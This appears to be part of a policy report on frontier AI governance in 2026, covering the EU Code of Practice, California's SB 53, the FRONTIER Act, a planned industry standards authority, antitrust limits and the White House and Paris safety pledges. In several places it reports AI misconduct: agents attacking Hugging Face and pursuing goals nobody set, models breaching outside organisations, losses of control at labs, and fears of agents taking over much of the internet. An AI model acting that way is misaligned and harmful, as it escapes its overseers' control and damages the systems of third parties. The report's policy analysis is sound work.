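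The EU is probably in this middle position, although nobody has measured the payoffs. A 10 per cent chance of a €600 million fine would cost a developer €60 million on average, which might not outweigh the profit from an early release. The chance of a fine depends on whether 36 evaluators can spot a problem and whether the Commission is willing to confront American companies while President Trump accuses the EU of targeting them.

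The law also gives the Code influence over companies that have not signed it. According to Mätzler, who represents model providers, the August requests show that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A non-signatory would then be safest doing roughly what the Code describes, because the regulator already knows and accepts that approach. The AI Office could still use the Code for comparison with Meta, which refused to sign it.

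### Whether refusing changed Meta's conduct

Meta is the closest available comparison, since it has the same legal duties as the signatories but rejected the Code. Its published record does not look clearly worse than theirs. Meta had a safety policy with capability thresholds before the Code existed, while two full signatories, Cohere and Mistral, had still not published any thresholds by the end of 2025. In the summer 2026 index, Meta also ranked above Mistral and xAI, which both accepted the safety chapter.

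OpenAI, a full signatory, is a fairer match for Meta in size. It ranks higher than Meta and, apparently unlike Meta, has agreed to let CAISI test its models. But OpenAI's detailed safety policy and its testing agreement both predate the Code, so the Code cannot explain either difference. Both companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Signing did not prevent the incidents of 2026 either. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned losses of control at three signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and at Meta, the one company that refused to sign.

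These comparisons suggest that the law mattered more than signing the Code, but they cannot prove it. One refusal is very little evidence, and because companies report under the Code mainly to a regulator, signatories may be giving the AI Office much better information than Meta does without public documents showing it. The AI Office could test this most clearly by publishing how often signatories and other companies missed deadlines, skipped outside evaluation or needed a second request, without revealing the contents of their reports.

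### Early codes and late standards

The Code is supposed to be temporary. Under the AI Act, companies can rely on it until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a formal standard written to support an EU law. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, which is stronger protection than the Code offers.

Harmonised standards have been late for another part of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The main duties for these systems were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the official reasons were the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new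 dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still unfinished.

This seems to confirm the complaint that formal standards are too slow for AI, but the high-risk standards have to serve many companies in very different fields, and national delegations have to agree on them. The Code's safety chapter concerns only a handful of developers. A standard for those developers alone might be quicker, though it would still require consensus, which the Code's 13 experts did not need.

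Others worry that writing detailed rules early locks in immature methods. A code written in early 2024 might have required the quick biology tests that Anthropic has since found inconclusive. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles and supervise them closely, then add specific rules as knowledge improves.

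Their advice depends on assumptions they list, including that risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. Their advice also requires close supervision, which a regulator with 36 evaluators may struggle to provide.

Some precision early on would also help rivals coordinate. Two developers could both claim to follow the principle that AI should be "safe and secure" while one tests for two months and the other for two days. Competitors could not spot this difference, though a regulator could.

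A sensible compromise would be to settle procedures early and leave measurement methods open. Procedures such as testing and reporting dates, access for outside evaluators and deadlines for reporting incidents will not become obsolete when a better biology test appears. The Code largely follows this approach, setting deadlines but asking for state-of-the-art evaluations without naming a particular test. The drawback is that companies' results remain hard to compare.

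### How California gives standards force

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but the law does not specify which tests developers must run.

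Suppose NIST settles on a voluntary baseline for measuring how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon. If a developer writes in its framework that it measures every new model against that baseline, it has to do so, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework or making a materially false statement about its compliance. The federal guideline is then binding on that developer because it chose to include it in its framework.

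A developer that prefers its own method can write that it uses that method instead. The law makes this choice public without requiring developers to adopt a standard, which helps if customers or journalists ask why one company rejected a standard that its competitors use. It helps much less if developers write that they "consider relevant standards where appropriate". A developer that fears penalties has good reason to use this wording because it is nearly impossible to violate.

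SB 53 has a stronger provision for incident reports. California's emergency office can designate a federal guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but it violates state law if it makes that choice and fails to comply. Designation could therefore give voluntary federal guidance legal force.

SB 53's penalties are small for the companies it covers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, so one fine would do little to deter a developer that expected to earn an extra $60 million by releasing six weeks early. The law probably relies more on embarrassment and on the risk that investors or injured people could use a broken promise as evidence in a lawsuit.

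### Verifiers and auditors

A published framework is easier to trust if someone independent checks it. In 2026, California passed SB 813, on independent verification of AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. As first introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct. Without such rules for private audits, a company can choose a lenient auditor, and nobody keeps a record of how that auditor's previous audits turned out.

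Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits of large frontier developers. But an auditor who only confirms that a developer followed its own framework adds little if the framework is weak, much like the auditors who certified chemical companies' management systems under Responsible Care. Published standards could help by letting auditors compare a developer's conduct with something other than its own framework.

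Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She says testers also need measurement standards, ways to tell affected parties about failed checks and a rule that companies must fix what the testers find.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would combine published frameworks, incident reports and audits nationwide. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Private verification organisations certified by CAISI would conduct audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Developers would have 15 days to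 report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger.

The draft would also have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's current budget. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

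Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. This arrangement deals with the worry about immature methods, but competition could reward lenient verifiers, and revoking a licence after an accident would come too late for the people harmed. If verifiers used different methods, developers would also find it harder to judge whether a rival's audit was as demanding as their own. CAISI could limit both problems by requiring every verifier to run a small set of common tests.

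The hardest political question is what happens to state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". A single national norm would help developers coordinate, because they would know which text their rivals were following. But if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced, they would be coordinating on a lower safety standard.

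OpenAI backed the bill in September, according to Rubio-Licht. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But by the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take over the committee responsible for the bill in January 2027, when a new Congress begins and any unpassed bill has to start again. Under Trahan's version, Illinois could keep a stricter audit than the federal one, and developers selling nationwide would probably have to meet Illinois's.

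## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

While Congress debates a federal law, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to write common safety standards themselves, through a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). All three already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with similar aims that they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

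### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. It publishes technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. In March 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Rivals can agree to this fairly easily because attackers who get past one company's safeguards will probably try the same method on the others, and the first company loses little by warning them. By April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

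The Forum does not inspect its members or certify that they follow its advice. SAFA would have more power to act and might itself take part in testing, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting that gives the fullest account of what SAFA would add. The Forum's membership is probably another reason to start a new body. Meta belongs to the Forum, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The other members would struggle to agree on a strict common test with Meta as a member.

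Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much. This person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations mainly to respond to public worry about a risk.

### From Hassabis's essay to a draft plan

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who was then running Google's AI work, proposed the idea in a July 2026 essay. Under his plan, a new US organisation would test leading models before their public release. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the body would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to pay for first-rate engineers and enough computing power for large tests.

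The three companies were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later and credited Hassabis with the idea.

At first the companies wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, which stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft lacked support inside the administration. These accounts could both be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government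 did more. On 24 September The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027.

A working group was considering candidates to lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says nobody had yet formally contacted some of the people under consideration.

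An aggregator's claim in early October that SAFA had formally launched is probably wrong. OpenAI had publicly confirmed only that work on the idea was under way, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December. The target date reported by The Information had not yet passed, so SAFA was still a plan, without a published charter, budget or standard. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He remains DeepMind's chair and says he will spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

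### What SAFA would do

SAFA's first reported task is to specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Suppose all three founders have promised to "work with outside experts before major releases". SAFA could define a major release and require companies to give at least two outside teams 20 working days with a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Rivals could then check each company's compliance with four yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues had to write such questions themselves to score the White House commitments, more than a year after the companies had signed.

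SAFA would also support third-party testing before release. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* reports that outside organisations would test models for safety and capability and judge the results by common criteria. These results could provide the evidence about rivals that Anthropic and OpenAI's conditional promises depend on.

A third task is to write rules for reporting incidents. According to Dünya, the rules might define which events count as serious, such as a model unexpectedly entering another system, getting around its restrictions or showing a dangerous ability. These details go beyond The Information's report and may be partly Dünya's own explanation. The rules would also have to require developers to look for incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations as far back as April. A 15-day deadline that starts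 when a company discovers a breach does not limit how long the breach can go undiscovered, and may give companies a reason not to check their logs.

Finally, SAFA would accredit auditors. Companies would be tempted to hire the most lenient one. Suppose a developer has a weak safety case, and each of five auditors has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting it. If SAFA assigns one auditor at random, the case passes 40 per cent of the time. If the developer can consult all five in private and publish the most favourable opinion, it passes 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵, assuming that the auditors judge independently). Accreditation alone does not prevent this, because all five auditors may be competent. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers to stop this "evaluator shopping". SAFA could do the same without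 any new law.

SAFA will probably be too late for the first round of audits, because the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

### Who is covered and who runs the tests

The working group has not settled who can join SAFA or which models it would examine. 李 reports that the first round is unlikely to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would write. A low threshold would bring in many small companies, while a high one might exempt everyone except the founders. The founders' own engineers would know best where each rival's models fall relative to the threshold.

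Leaving Meta out would weaken norms on releasing models more than norms on containing agents, because attackers could switch to a Meta model if it had weaker safeguards.

Members of the working group also disagree about whether SAFA should run tests or only set standards. Some want it to run tests in addition to CAISI's, because they doubt that CAISI has the money or technical staff to examine increasingly complex models. An industry-funded laboratory could pay staff much more than an agency with $10 million a year. But if SAFA ran tests, it would compete with the auditors it accredits and test the products of the companies that fund it. Barnes's candidacy raises a similar difficulty, because METR would presumably seek accreditation.

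The two bodies could divide the work by subject. CAISI can involve security agencies and use classified facilities, so it is better placed to test whether a model helps with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. SAFA could concentrate on whether agents stay within their authorised scope, which depends less on secret knowledge about foreign threats than on knowledge of how developers train and run their models. The companies have not said whether they favour this division. Without it, a developer might have to submit the same model to both bodies and could quote whichever result it preferred.

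### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. It dates from 2007, when the main association of securities dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The industry pays for it, but industry members do not hold a majority on its board.

FINRA's authority comes from federal law. A company that buys and sells securities for the public must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and join FINRA. FINRA sets exams for brokers, inspects member firms and investigates complaints. If a broker persuades a retired customer to put all her savings into a risky fund that pays him a high commission, FINRA can charge him with breaking its rules, hold a hearing and then fine him, suspend him or bar him from the industry. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the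 SEC and then to a federal court.

The SEC also supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's proposed rules, inspects its work and can change its rules, so it could step in if brokers used their influence to make the rules too lenient.

| | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Voluntary, with terms still undecided |
| Government oversight | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | None planned |
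| Penalties | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the industry | No announced powers |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | No announced procedure |

SAFA would resemble FINRA mostly in how it is funded. A developer that disliked a SAFA standard could leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public. INPO worked without compulsory membership, but its members needed insurance and feared the nuclear regulator. AI developers could face some similar pressure if insurers or large customers required SAFA's approval, though none appears to have promised to do so.

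Legal powers do not guarantee competence either. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm and missed one of the largest frauds in history.

### One company's pledge and its imitator

SAFA may take months to publish a standard. A single developer can set a norm faster by adopting a practice and challenging the others to follow, as Anthropic tried to do in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

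Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would check whether it kept its promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

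He acknowledged that Anthropic's own reports were not enough, even at hundreds of pages, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

OpenAI soon made the same pledge. The norm seems to have spread from one company to another without a standards body or a penalty, but OpenAI's agents had also just attacked another company, and outside evaluators were an obvious way to regain trust. OpenAI had already let METR investigate that attack in August.

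Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way that practices spread. When a recruit tells him that a safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Amodei is not a neutral source, and thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice to please Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism is still plausible for practices that engineers can see and value, though it would do less to spread a tedious reporting rule.

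Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The best independent evidence on whether either company has kept its pledge comes from METR, which spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with wide uncertainty, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's Ajeya Cotra said the findings seemed to show that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Evaluators provide much better evidence when they can publish unfavourable judgements like this one.

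The study also shows the limits of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR's work may have begun before the September pledge, so it is unclear whether the pledge made it possible. According to thezvi, the developers give evaluators some access but not full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has therefore partly kept its promise. OpenAI may have done the same, but there is less public evidence that it has.

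SAFA could define terms such as "employee-like access." A standard might list the code, training records and internal messages that evaluators can see, and limit redactions to named categories such as trade secrets and details useful to attackers. It could also require developers to disclose how many conclusions they redacted.

Anthropic has since adopted more restrictive practices. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company paused new general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. No competitor appears to have copied the 14-day rule, though Anthropic announced it only on 30 November. The rule would test whether companies imitate each other's safety practices better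 than embedded evaluators did, because copying it would directly slow a rival's research.

### What antitrust law allows

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination on the pace of AI development would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The difficulty is the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

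Suppose three developers agree to run the same four-week safety test and release a model whenever it passes. The test delays releases as a by-product, but a company that builds a safer model can still get to market first. If the developers instead agree only that none of them will release a model before March, customers have to wait even if one company finishes its safety work in January.

The developers have hurt their own position by talking about slowing down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law protects restrictions necessary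 to a legitimate joint project.

A safety motive is not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the law does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers that defended an agreed release date by arguing that racing is dangerous would face much the same answer.

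Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical safety information from making agreements about products and timing. The ranking below simplifies its analysis.

| What developers might agree to do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share vulnerabilities, incident reports and defences | Low |
| Test models together | Fairly low, if the cooperation is necessary for safety |
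| Set common standards and conditions for release | Moderate, and higher if the standards exclude rivals |
| Fix a release date or pace of development | High |

Most of SAFA's planned tasks belong in the first three rows.

Companies still lack official guidance on how far they may collaborate. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said that his team was watching how AI companies shared information but was open to "creative solutions". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that in September AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

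The Justice Department thinks the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the antitrust division, said existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. He cited a 2014 policy statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. The department was considering new guidance for AI, and companies can already submit a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Two prominent former enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption.

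A favourable letter from the Justice Department would help SAFA, but state governments and private plaintiffs can still bring their own cases, and a court may give the department's opinion weight without having to follow it. By 21 September a private lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

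FINRA has an advantage here too. US courts have sometimes shielded stock exchanges' rules from antitrust law because the SEC actively supervised them. But in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had cut off two outside dealers' telephone connections to its members without a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. By forgoing government oversight, SAFA's founders may have lost the best argument for similar protection.

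Antitrust law can also punish companies for agreeing to limit what they do for safety. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. SAFA's standards should therefore be minimums that any member is free to exceed. If a standard requires four weeks of testing, a developer must be able to test for six without asking its rivals' permission.

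### Rules that burden rivals

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs safeguards but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. People with no competing model to sell have also made the charge. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

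Even a sensible rule can favour large companies. If a full set of accredited tests costs $20 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on testing one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The smaller company might drop its model or sell itself to a larger rival, even if its model were no more dangerous than the larger developer's.

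The founders could also choose requirements that they already meet. All three sell access to models that run on computers they control or rent, so they can watch for misuse and switch a model off. Developers of open models cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights. A standard requiring every developer to monitor its users would effectively ban open models above the threshold. There is a real safety argument for treating open models differently, because a developer cannot repair a dangerous model after release. But the case for a ban depends on how dangerous the model is, and a monitoring rule would also apply to harmless ones.

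Something similar happened in the building industry in the early 1980s, when a private US association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which many states and cities copied into law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by four votes. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law. The association had ordinary rules for membership and voting, but its largest commercial members still used them against a competitor.

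SAFA's founders could err in the opposite direction and write easy rules for themselves. They might be strict about monitoring users, which they do well, and lenient about the powerful models they use internally for months before release. Someone who looked only at the number or length of the standards would not easily notice either problem.

The founders mainly reply that they also want outside control. In his first essay, Amodei noted that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation for their own benefit. In the second, according to thezvi, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a federal law that lets states set stricter rules and leaves developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Hassabis proposed a body with US government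 backing, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for a federal regulator.

This reply is fairly convincing about the founders' intentions, since a company that wanted only to write its own rules would not ask for a regulator that could block its models. It is less convincing about SAFA, because they dropped the government oversight they had asked for. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects to a regulator as well. He argues that developers with large legal departments get to write the rules aimed at them, and that Amodei says too little about who would keep the regulator honest.

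SAFA could answer much of the criticism through its design. It could base thresholds on what a model can do, charge small developers less for tests, and give Cohere and open-model developers votes before it writes the first standard. It also has a legal incentive to be open. Under a 2004 US law, a standards organisation can limit what it would have to pay if it lost an antitrust case, provided it notifies the government in advance, is open, balances the interests of those affected and offers appeals. The law protects only the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face full damages.

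## The White House, Paris and Dumfries House pledges of late 2026

While Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning SAFA, three sets of promises appeared within ten weeks, none of them carrying penalties. President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Macron of France hosted the signing of a declaration in Paris on 9 November, and a British charity published ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

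### Four measures in 308 words

The one-page White House document goes by two names. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it online as the accord, while Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs* gives the second half as its title.

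Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
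2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives both sets of reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that its measures might later become law.

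Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, an Associated Press story, reports that the accord is 308 words long, an average of at most 77 words per measure. AI Central, a blog critical of the large developers, points out that the accord uses "should" throughout. A company without a board committee could therefore argue that it had ignored advice, not broken a promise. Yeni Şafak reports that the signatories did commit their companies to adopting the framework, so the accord as a whole is a pledge, but it is hard to hold anyone to its individual measures.

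AI Central also claims that every signatory already had all four layers. This is probably right about internal oversight, since METR had found that all twelve published safety policies, including those of the six signatories, provide for oversight of the company's compliance. The evidence on outside checks is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to give embedded evaluators much deeper access than the accord requires. When the Associated Press asked the signatories about their plans, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Google pointed to a post about its testing, and Meta to changes to how its board works. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not respond.

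The accord therefore requires little of OpenAI and Anthropic, and possibly more of xAI and Nvidia. In Test or Rush, a developer that would like to test doesn't because it doubts its rivals will, so a modest promise from the least trusted rival may help coordination more than another promise from the most careful one. But the other developers would need some way to check that the rival had kept its promise.

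### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set some, CNA reported, citing a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor for the same purpose |
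| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

A company that promises to hire an auditor "soon" can delay indefinitely without breaking its promise. If the promise has a deadline, a journalist can ask on 1 January whether the company has an auditor, and "not yet" means it missed the deadline. Six companies with five milestones each give 30 such yes-or-no questions. A shared deadline also means no company has to go first and wait to see whether its rivals follow.

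The Seoul deadline got several companies to publish safety policies, but the contents varied greatly. The new deadlines may similarly get companies to hire auditors without ensuring good audits. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding, but nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

None of the milestones requires a company to test a model before release or delay it after a bad result. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". The first board reviews are due about 18 weeks after the signing, so a company could release several models before its board committee first meets.

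The milestones also leave important terms undefined. An "external auditor" could be a specialist laboratory that tries to make the model misbehave, or an accounting firm that confirms that written procedures exist. A developer could sign a contract with either on 31 December and meet the deadline before the auditor has seen anything. Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It is also unclear whether the auditor may publish its findings, and whether each company writes its own "minimum" standards.

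An internal team is of little use if managers can ignore it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI did not act on staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and they complained that "fear and unclear rules" hampered safety work. OpenAI replied that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Asking only whether a team exists would not reveal such a dispute. A better milestone would require the team to report directly to the board committee and the company to publish how many of the team's warnings managers had overruled.

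### The Paris call

The French declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is longer and in some ways more demanding. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers joined the discussion behind it, most of them by video. The declaration contains three groups of commitments.

The first group concerns evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test methods and results. The promise of a standard format may be the most useful one for coordination in any of the three texts, because rival developers could then compare results. However, the format does not exist yet, and the text sets no date for it.

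The second group concerns responsibility. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise therefore covers models before release, which the AI Act may not.

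The third group concerns warnings. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But they commit only to "exploring" whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

Qualifications weaken several of these promises. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so a company that now gives testers two days with a model could continue to do so. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Even if developers reported results in a common format, they would therefore have no agreed threshold for stopping a release.

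The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds little in the EU, where companies already have to obey the AI Act, but it might matter more in the United States. If NIST's guidance on measuring uplift counted as a recognised standard, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would have promised to follow a document that US law leaves optional. The companies could reasonably reply that the clause doesn't cover voluntary guidance.

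### Who signed in Paris

The governments that signed have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

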